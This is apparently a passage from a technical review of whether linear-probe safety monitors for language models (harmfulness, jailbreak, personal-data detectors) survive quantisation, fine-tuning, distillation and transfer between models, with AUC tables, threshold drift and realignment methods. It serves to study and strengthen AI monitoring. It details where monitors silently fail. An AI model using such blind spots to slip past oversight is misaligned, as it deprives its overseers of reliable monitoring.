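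The result also depends on the definition of the property. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues describes a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A claim that a property is no longer linearly readable therefore needs to specify the layer, the labels and the test data.

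### Moving monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor also tried to move safety monitors between real models. They fitted 11 probes to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They then ran about 21,000 different texts through Qwen and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and used the paired activations to fit a linear map from Mistral's activations to the part of Qwen's activations that the probes use. They used no labels for Mistral until the final test. As a control, they did the same with a Qwen model whose weights were random.

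| Property | AUC on Qwen-7B | AUC on Mistral 7B | AUC on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The equal-output theorem cannot explain these results, because the two models give different answers, their activations have 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, and the probes use a layer three quarters of the way through. The results are therefore separate evidence that independently trained models can encode some properties in linearly related ways. They are weaker evidence that the transferred monitors would be usable, since AUC can overstate how well a monitor works. Lee and Kondor say that a transferred monitor may need further validation before deployment.

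How well probes transfer depends a good deal on the texts used to fit the map. When the team used only film reviews for a transfer to a smaller Qwen model, the sentiment probe scored 0.966, but the toxicity probe scored 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. With the full collection of texts, the toxicity and jailbreaking scores rose to 0.905 and 0.942. Film reviews contain few jailbreaks, so they give little information about how the two models' activations correspond on jailbreaks.

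The set of probes can also fail to cover a property. Lee and Kondor removed each probe in turn, rebuilt the map using only the directions that the remaining ten measure, and passed the removed probe through it. On Mistral, the score for sentiment fell from 0.972 to 0.490 and the score for toxicity from 0.926 to 0.636. But the score for jailbreaking rose from 0.669 to 0.922, apparently because jailbreaking overlaps with toxicity and harmful content. Mistral's activations must therefore contain a direction that separates jailbreaks fairly well, which the original map missed. Anyone who saw only the original score might have wrongly concluded that jailbreaking was not linearly readable in Mistral.

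A map between the full activations avoids the loss, and kept sentiment at 0.972 even when no other probe covered it. Lee and Kondor still see an advantage in the narrower map, because the share of a probe's direction that lies within the span of the others can warn of poor transfer without any labels. A low share did go with poor transfer on average, but the measure was unreliable for individual properties. In a test with 13 probes, the jailbreaking probe had a share of 16% and scored 0.927 on Mistral, while the privacy violations probe had a share of 21% and scored 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. A monitoring team would need to run labelled examples through the new model to find out whether a moved probe still works.

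## Do monitors survive routine updates to a model?

Developers often quantise or fine-tune a model after fitting a monitor to it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often these updates make the monitor less accurate. Quantisation seldom did, but fine-tuning did in about 45% of the tests.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan fitted linear probes as monitors on two open-weight assistants, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. One monitor separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and another was for detecting personal data. A third, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. The fourth separated high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones, using synthetic prompts built from matched templates. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers.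 Duan fitted five probes for every combination of model, monitor and layer, each on a different random sample of the training data.

Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes: one on general instructions, one on safe behaviour and refusal, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more merged those LoRA additions permanently into the weights. The last was a fine-tune on safety data alone with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA addition on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

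A cell in the benchmark is one probe tested after one update. The full grid has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which Duan completed 2,520. The other 360 needed quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available. Write *A* for the probe's AUC on the original model and *A*′ for its AUC on the updated model, with the same test prompts. Before the full run, Duan fixed these criteria:

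- a big drop, if *A*′ − *A* ≤ −0.05
- an operational failure, if *A*′ < 0.70
- eligibility, if *A* ≥ 0.75, so that there was a working monitor to lose.

All 2,520 cells were eligible.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
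| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Only 16 of the 840 quantised cells, or 1.9%, had a big drop. With any cut-off for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate stays below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Although the benchmark doesn't test it directly, this explanation fits the theory in the previous section.

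However, the 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight training runs, four on each model, because the merged versions reuse the same LoRA additions and the other cells vary only the probe. Duan calculated the 95% interval for the LoRA big-drop rate, 40% to 47%, as if the cells were independent, so it is much too narrow to forecast the results of somebody else's fine-tune. Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with three random seeds, and the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result.

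I am more sceptical of the claim that QLoRA is especially damaging. The LoRA rows average over general, safety and privacy training, while the QLoRA row contains only safety training, so the difference may come from the data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares the two methods on the same refusal data, and QLoRA was not consistently worse. On a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, LoRA lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 8.0 to 9.7 points (hundredths) and QLoRA by 9.3 to 9.8. On the 7-billion version, LoRA lowered it by 5.1 to 8.1 points and QLoRA by 4.8 to 5.8.

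The results do support the main contrast. Quantisation alone changed the average AUC by less than half a point on the larger model. On the smaller model, it lowered AUC by up to 3.6 points, mostly at a single layer. Most of the fine-tunes also lowered AUC more on the smaller model. Large commercial models might therefore be less fragile, but two sizes from one family are too few to tell.

Quantisation can still move the direction a probe relies on. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) compared the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in a small Qwen model before and after simulated quantisation. The direction did not detectably move at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it turned by about 15 degrees, more than sampling noise would explain. A probe can still rank prompts correctly after some rotation, which is probably why Duan saw so few big drops.

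A probe that stays steady after quantisation also doesn't show that the model behaves as safely as before. Varshney cites a study in which 4-bit quantisation lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while answer quality held up, and probes were poor at detecting the damage.

Simulations had suggested much worse results than Duan found. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted the vectors that a safety classifier reads by about one degree. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The real updates in Duan's benchmark were far gentler at the median, so an artificial shift seems a poor guide to how often monitors fail. But the simulation does illustrate why a developer shouldn't rely on a monitor's own confidence to tell whether it still works.

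### Which monitors fail

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in true positive rate at 1% false positives | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

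These rates include the quantised cells, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantisation caused only 16 big drops across all four monitors, so at least 344 of the personal-data monitor's 360 came from its 420 fine-tuned cells. At least 82% of those cells therefore had a big drop. By the same arithmetic, about 43% of them failed outright, compared with about 6% for each of the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors. The personal-data monitor therefore accounts for most of the overall 13.75% failure rate. It started closest to the failure line and was tested on a fine-tune aimed at personal data.

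AUC can hide damage to a monitor. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC loss was only 0.014, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 11.7 percentage points fewer of the high-stakes cases. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because Duan used at most 1,000 examples per monitor and kept 30% for testing. That leaves about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one false positive. The synthetic prompts are another weakness, but the contrast between updates doesn't depend on them. Without the high-stakes monitor, big drops occur in 2.5% of quantised cells, 47.6% of LoRA cells and 58.9% of QLoRA cells.

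Duan concludes from the refusal monitor that retraining a behaviour need not make its monitor stale. But the labels for that monitor describe the prompt, not the model's response. A probe can still recognise unsafe prompts after the model has started answering them, so the 7.9% figure is weak evidence about monitors that predict whether a model will refuse. The stability also may not generalise. Bakker and Louizos used the same collection of prompts, and their ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points after fine-tuning on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The two studies used different training data, and nobody has explained the disagreement.

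The subject of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the amount. In Duan's tests, safety training did most of the damage to the harmfulness monitor, and privacy training did the most damage to the personal-data monitor. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general dataset and on a safety dataset for equal numbers of steps. With the threshold frozen, a harmfulness probe's false positive rate was five to six times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, after the safety training as after the general training. The error was largest after only 25 training steps and smaller after 100 or 400. Each result comes from a single training run, but they are a reason to test monitors even after brief fine-tuning.

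Monitors that read a model's responses may degrade more than these figures suggest. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found an average loss of 0.082 for probes reading responses and 0.030 for probes reading prompts.

### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe can fail after an update because the model represents the property in a different direction or because it no longer represents it at all. To tell which had happened, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the old ones had lost. So in most of these cells the property was still linearly readable but in a new direction, a change called representational drift.

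In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) independently found the same thing in much smaller models. Probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but a linear map with a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

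Refitting doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded working code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The other half may reflect information that the model lost or that a linear probe can no longer read. Duan's benchmark doesn't include reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily.

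These updates all had ordinary aims, so the figures measure accidental damage, not what happens when someone trains a model to defeat its monitor.

### Realigning the activations

The simplest remedy for drift is to fit a new probe. If the monitor classifies prompts, the developer can reuse the old labels, because the update doesn't change whether a prompt asks for a bomb recipe. But the labelled texts may be unavailable. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) mentions data that a developer has deleted or that cannot leave a private system. Realignment needs no labels, only texts that both versions of the model can process.

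The developer runs a set of unlabelled prompts through the original model and the updated one, and records the activations at the layer the probe reads. Each prompt *i* gives a pair, *x*ᵢ from the original and *x*ᵢ′ from the updated model. The developer then looks for a matrix *A* that turns the second into the first as closely as possible, for example by minimising

Σᵢ ‖*A* *x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ‖²

When a new request arrives, the monitor applies the old probe to the mapped activation:

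score = *w*·(*A* *x*′) + *b*

In the earlier example of a model that swaps its two numbers, the fitted matrix would swap them back, and the harmful request would again score 1.6. Since *w*·(*A* *x*′) equals (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*x*′, the developer can compute the new coefficients *A*ᵀ*w* once. The realigned monitor then takes no more computation to run than the original.

Duan fitted one such map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that did not appear in the tests. In 105 of the 216 cases, the monitor had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the monitor in all of the other 111, which included 51 of the 54 cases for personal data.

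Duan counted a cell as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This rule is lenient, since a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, but the probes recovered much more than it required. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and after realignment their AUC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

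Two controls support the idea that the map captures a real correspondence between the models. In one, Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map was fitted to activations from unrelated prompts. In the other, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. Both changes made the probes much worse.

Realignment has limits. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that followed probes through three stages of training in two other models. Realignment closed much of the gap in that study, but sometimes did worse than a refitted probe or the old probe left unchanged. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports that better alignment of activations between separately built models did not mean better probe transfer, so a close fit is not enough to certify a monitor. Realignment also requires the original model, which a provider has but an outside auditor may not.

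Another approach is to give the probe inputs that drift less when the model is updated. Bakker and Louizos combined a prompt's activations from six layers, measured their angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, and used those angles as the probe's input. After the same refusal fine-tunes, these probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the 3-billion-parameter one. A version that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in most tests on the larger model.

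### Predicting which monitors will fail

A company with many monitors and frequent updates may not be able to retest all the monitors at once. Duan therefore trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These facts included the type of monitor and update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

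Duan compared the method with tables of past averages, such as the average loss for each combination of update and layer. Duan scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the cells in exactly the right order of damage and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the actual order. Each test withheld one category from the training data to imitate new situations.

| Withheld from training | Best table of averages | Best trained predictor |
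|---|---|---|
| A family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| A single update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| A type of monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| A model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The trained predictor was better each time, but it helped least with a new model, where its advantage of 0.026 fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. The benchmark has only two models, so that test meant learning from one and predicting the other. If a company can recheck only 30% of its monitors, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler method. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

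### Frozen thresholds

The predictions and repairs in Duan's study concern AUC, which doesn't show whether a monitor's old threshold still works. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. If it raises every score by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2%. The AUC stays the same in both cases because the order of the scores doesn't change. In an artificial example by Varshney, a uniform shift of this kind left the AUC unchanged but reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0%.

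Shire and Kim looked for this effect in 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion weights. They fitted a probe for harmful prompts to the earlier version, set its threshold at a 1% false positive rate, and applied both unchanged to the later version.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | True positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw model to assistant | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
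| Gemma 2 9B, raw model to assistant | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, assistants | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last stage of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 ways of dividing the data.) The update between the two Mistral assistants is more dangerous, because the monitor missed half of the harmful prompts it used to catch and also raised fewer alarms. None of the monitors in the 18 main tests, including these two, was stale by Duan's criteria. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the false positive rate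 changed by similar amounts.

How often an update shifts a monitor's false positive rate depends on the update and the set-up. The rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, which mostly turned raw text predictors into assistants. In the second part, which mostly updated existing assistants, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. A provider updating a deployed assistant is closer to the second case. But the two parts also formatted prompts differently, and some releases changed the model's configuration as well as its weights, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the change.

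Across nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, the median AUC loss in this study was about 0.009, a quarter of what Duan found for LoRA. The probes in this study averaged activations over the whole prompt, while Duan's used only the last token's, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference. Other work, including *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), also finds good transfer by AUC.

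A developer can easily check for a threshold problem by saving the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, running them through the updated model and counting how many the monitor flags. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, Shire and Kim found that this count identified about 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out such a change in about 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified 2% of those changes.

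Realignment did not reliably solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on three groups of nine updates. With an unrestricted linear map, the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests in the first part of the study. But a new threshold corrects only the false positive rate. After the first Mistral update in the table, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

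## Why do some probes carry over to later models?

A frozen probe can stay accurate through much heavier training than the LoRA fine-tunes in Duan's benchmark. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from four base models (raw text predictors) and applied them unchanged to two later models built from each. In the later models, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

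### Four base models and eight successors

The base models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, the smallest of which specialised in mathematics. Each base model had two successors. Its own developer made it into an assistant, and DeepSeek made a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The reasoning models count as distilled because they learned from R1's outputs, but they started from the base models' weights. The probes also came from the base models, so the result doesn't cover probes from R1.

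Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person. The prompts fall into eight types, and Tsatsos trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. The probe's input was the average activation over the last eight tokens, at whichever layer worked best on the training types. To measure rotation, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones to get each model's "safety direction", then took the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

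| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC of old probe | Assistant: rotation | Assistant: AUC of old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The angle was a poor predictor of the change in AUC. The safety direction also did not turn unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts.

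These figures rule out a large loss better than a small one. For the distilled mathematics model, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is wider because any two of the training sets share six of their seven groups. The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, models trained that way had activations almost identical to the base model's, so the run could not test whether a probe survives a real change.

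### How much should a rotation cost?

The distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B makes a good worked example. Let *d*′ be the gap between the average scores of unsafe and safe prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If both classes' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has mean *d*′σ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

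AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. A new probe fitted to the distilled model had an AUC of 0.930, which gives *d*′ ≈ 2.09. If a rotation by an angle θ leaves the old probe with a share cos θ of that separation, then:

- cos 35.1° ≈ 0.82
- 0.82 × 2.09 ≈ 1.71
- Φ(1.71/√2) ≈ 0.886

The old probe actually scored 0.897. That corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.79, or 86% of the new probe's separation. (The average of the shares in the eight test groups is slightly different, at 88%.)

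The cosine prediction assumes that the activations of each class spread equally in every direction. It also assumes that the old probe points along the old safety direction, and that the rotation of this direction is the only reason the old probe does worse than a new one. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a trained probe takes this into account.

Suppose activations have two independent numbers and the old probe uses only the first. The average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.7) in the successor. The safety direction has turned by 35 degrees, but the gap in the old probe's average scores is still 1. If both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a new probe that uses both can reach a separation of *d*′ = √(1² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.22. The old probe's *d*′ is 1, which is 82% of that,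 as the cosine of 35 degrees predicts. If the second number has a standard deviation of 3, the best new probe reaches only √(1² + (0.7/3)²) ≈ 1.03, and the old one keeps 97% of the available separation.

In both versions of the example, the old probe does exactly as well on the successor as it did on the base model. The cosine compares it with a new probe trained on the successor, which is a harder standard when the successor separates the classes more clearly, as all eight successors did. On the original Llama, the old probe's AUC of 0.908 corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.88. It lost about 5% of that separation when moved to the distilled model, where it fell 14% short of the new probe.

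All four distilled models kept more separation than the cosine predicts, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and some of the assistants kept more than predicted while others kept less. The worked example shows how a large rotation can occur with only a small loss, but it doesn't establish that this happened in these models.

### A new test set did more damage than a new model

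A probe that still works after a model update may be detecting little more than vocabulary, as Wang and colleagues found for probes with narrow training data. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on only the text of the prompts. The best classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below that of every probe.

The advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, another public collection, which was not used to train either the probes or the text classifiers. This test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

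| Probe on its base model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

Changing the test prompts lowered the probes' AUC by 0.09 to 0.24. Applying the same probes to the later models then changed AUC on OR-Bench by only −0.015 to +0.053. The probes carried over about as well as before, but they were partly detecting alarming language. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips.

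The last two columns use the probe's default threshold of zero. Tsatsos also tried setting the threshold at the level that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. That threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because they scored lower. The models had not changed, so a threshold can fail because of new prompts as well as new weights.

### Reusing a whole dictionary of features

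Sparse autoencoders can test whether more of a model's internal arrangement has survived than a single probe can. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. If a dictionary from the base model still describes a later model's activations, much of the base model's internal arrangement must have survived.

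In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced one layer's activations in a chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. According to figures Tsatsos cites for Mistral 7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the performance, and a dictionary trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%.

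The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during fine-tuning. It also failed on tokens with exceptionally large activations, which were under 1% of all tokens and mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. A monitor that reads a single token could do much worse than average if that token is one of these.

Two years later, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Feature Drift* (2026) on six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The reconstructions were 7–8% worse on the chat models. About 5% came from switching the test text from web pages to conversations, and only 2–3% from switching the model. The change of text mattered more than the change of model, as it did in the OR-Bench results.

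But a probe may not carry over even when the dictionary does. On 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat models' activations pointed in clearly different directions. The dictionary still described both, but only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, because the same features respond in different contexts. In Gemma 2 2B, they identified the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful instructions before chat training and the 64 that did so afterwards. Only five features were on both lists. A monitor built from the first list would mostly track the wrong features in the chat model.

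### Moving probes between separately built models

Common ancestry seems to explain much of why frozen probes work on later models. Models that start from the same weights begin with the same internal coordinates, and training then moves them apart. Separately trained models don't start with shared coordinates, so moving a probe between them requires fitting a map or describing the activations in shared terms. Bakker and Louizos applied ordinary probes from Llama 3.1 8B directly to Mistral 7B and vice versa. The two models have the same number of layers and the same activation length but come from separate training runs, and the probes performed at chance in the main tests.

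A fairly simple map between two models' activations is often enough to transfer a probe. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with a constant shift between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted one map in each direction and penalised the pair if applying both did not return the original activation. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to the 160-million version was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Other tools transferred less reliably. Directions that change the language of a model's answers worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and whole autoencoders needed further training.

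*Train Once, Transfer Where?*, by Engin Deniz Alpman and Hüseyin Oktay Altun, extends this to all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). The team fitted the map on 600 unlabelled sentences and allowed it only to rotate or reflect the activations. The share below is how much of a native probe's AUC above 0.5 the transferred probe kept in the first 12 pairs the team tested.

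| Property | AUC of native probe | AUC of transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness ratings | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Truth of statements | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

These are results for probes that use the difference between the two classes' average activations as *w*. Standard logistic probes, the kind Duan used, did worse on three of the four properties and about equally well on harmlessness ratings. Alpman and Altun varied the probe between two extremes with the formula

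*w*(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γ*sI*]⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class averages, Σ describes how activations vary within the classes, *s* is the average variance and *I* is the identity matrix. At γ = 1, the probe is just the difference in averages. Near γ = 0, it gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. For the truth of statements, raising γ from 0.001 to 1 barely changed the AUC on the original model, from 0.853 to 0.873, but raised the transferred AUC from 0.602 to 0.824.

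One likely reason is that the directions with the most variation correspond much better between models. Directions with less variation can help a probe on its own model, but they are harder to estimate and more specific to that model. This explanation is incomplete. The team had predicted that the simple probe's advantage would shrink with more training data, but it did not shrink as predicted on any of the four tasks.

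The same directions help explain why a closer-fitting map can transfer a probe less well. An unrestricted map reduces its average error on ordinary sentences partly by shrinking directions that vary little in those sentences. With 20,000 sentences, one such map compressed the least variable quarter of directions about seven times as much as the most variable quarter, and about 40% of the mathematics probe's strength came from outside the most variable quarter. A rotation doesn't shrink any directions, but it isn't always the better choice after an ordinary update. Dingeto found that a rotation recovered only about half of what a probe had lost through further training.

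Transfer was weaker for behaviour. When probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple version and from 0.82 to 0.62 for the logistic one. The models often differed in which prompts made them change their answers, so part of the drop came from using a probe fitted to one model's behaviour to predict another's. Bakker and Louizos found a failure that is harder to explain. Their probes for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem correctly were close to chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

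A developer with labelled examples has little reason to transfer a probe. For unsafe prompts, the transferred probe was only as good as a new one trained on at most four labelled examples. For mathematics, it was only as good as a new one trained on 57.

### Why did the LoRA tests look worse?

About 45% of the fine-tuned cells in Duan's benchmark lost at least 0.05 AUC, while none of Tsatsos's eight averages fell by more than 0.011. The studies differ in several ways.

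| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Broad training that turned a base model into an assistant or reasoning model | Small fine-tunes of an assistant on general, safety or privacy data |
| Property monitored | Unsafe prompts in XSTest | Four properties, one of them using XSTest |
| Layer | The best one on the training groups | Six fixed layers, from 4 to 24 |
| Tokens read | Average of the last eight, in plain text | The last one, in chat format |
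| Main result | Average change in AUC | Share of probes with a big drop |

The property being monitored explains much of the difference in results. Duan's stable refusal monitor used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos, and its median AUC fell by only 0.005. Even if all 50 of its big drops followed fine-tuning, they would make up only 12% of its 420 fine-tuned cells. By contrast, most of the personal-data monitor's fine-tuned cells had a big drop. The two studies therefore agree on the XSTest prompts, where they overlap most.

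However, the ordinary probes that Bakker and Louizos tested on XSTest did lose accuracy after the model was fine-tuned on only a few hundred examples. DeepSeek used 800,000, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference.

The subject of the training data may matter more. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 7B, one of Duan's two models, before and after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning mainly changed a small subset of autoencoder features, which the model's mathematical ability appeared to depend on. If safety or privacy training also mainly changes a small subset of features, it will do the most damage to monitors that read those features, as Duan's results suggest. Broad distillation, by contrast, rotated the safety direction about as much as unrelated control directions. Nobody seems to have measured those control directions in Duan's fine-tuned models,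 which would test this explanation directly.

Layer choice looks less important. Tsatsos also tried a simple difference-in-averages classifier at every layer, and the largest average loss at any layer was 0.030, below Duan's cut-off. Duan found damage at most depths after LoRA.

Token averaging could matter more, because it smooths out changes that affect single tokens. If an update shifted eight tokens' scores by independent random amounts, their average would vary only about a third as much as one token's score (1/√8 ≈ 0.35). Shifts in neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The chat format also complicates the comparison, because Duan's probes read the end of a chat template and Tsatsos's prompts had no template. An experiment that changed only which tokens the probe reads, on the same fine-tuned model, could show how much averaging contributes.

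Averages can also hide losses that would count as failures under Duan's method. With one fixed layer, the probe that was moved to the distilled Llama lost 0.019 on average, but it lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Each group has only 50 to 75 prompts, so the exact losses are uncertain, but both exceed Duan's cut-off.

Finally, as in Shire and Kim's tests, the false positive rate could change while AUC stayed steady. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Their AUC on OR-Bench fell by at most 0.015 from the base to the distilled models.

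## Can a provider monitor models its customers have fine-tuned?

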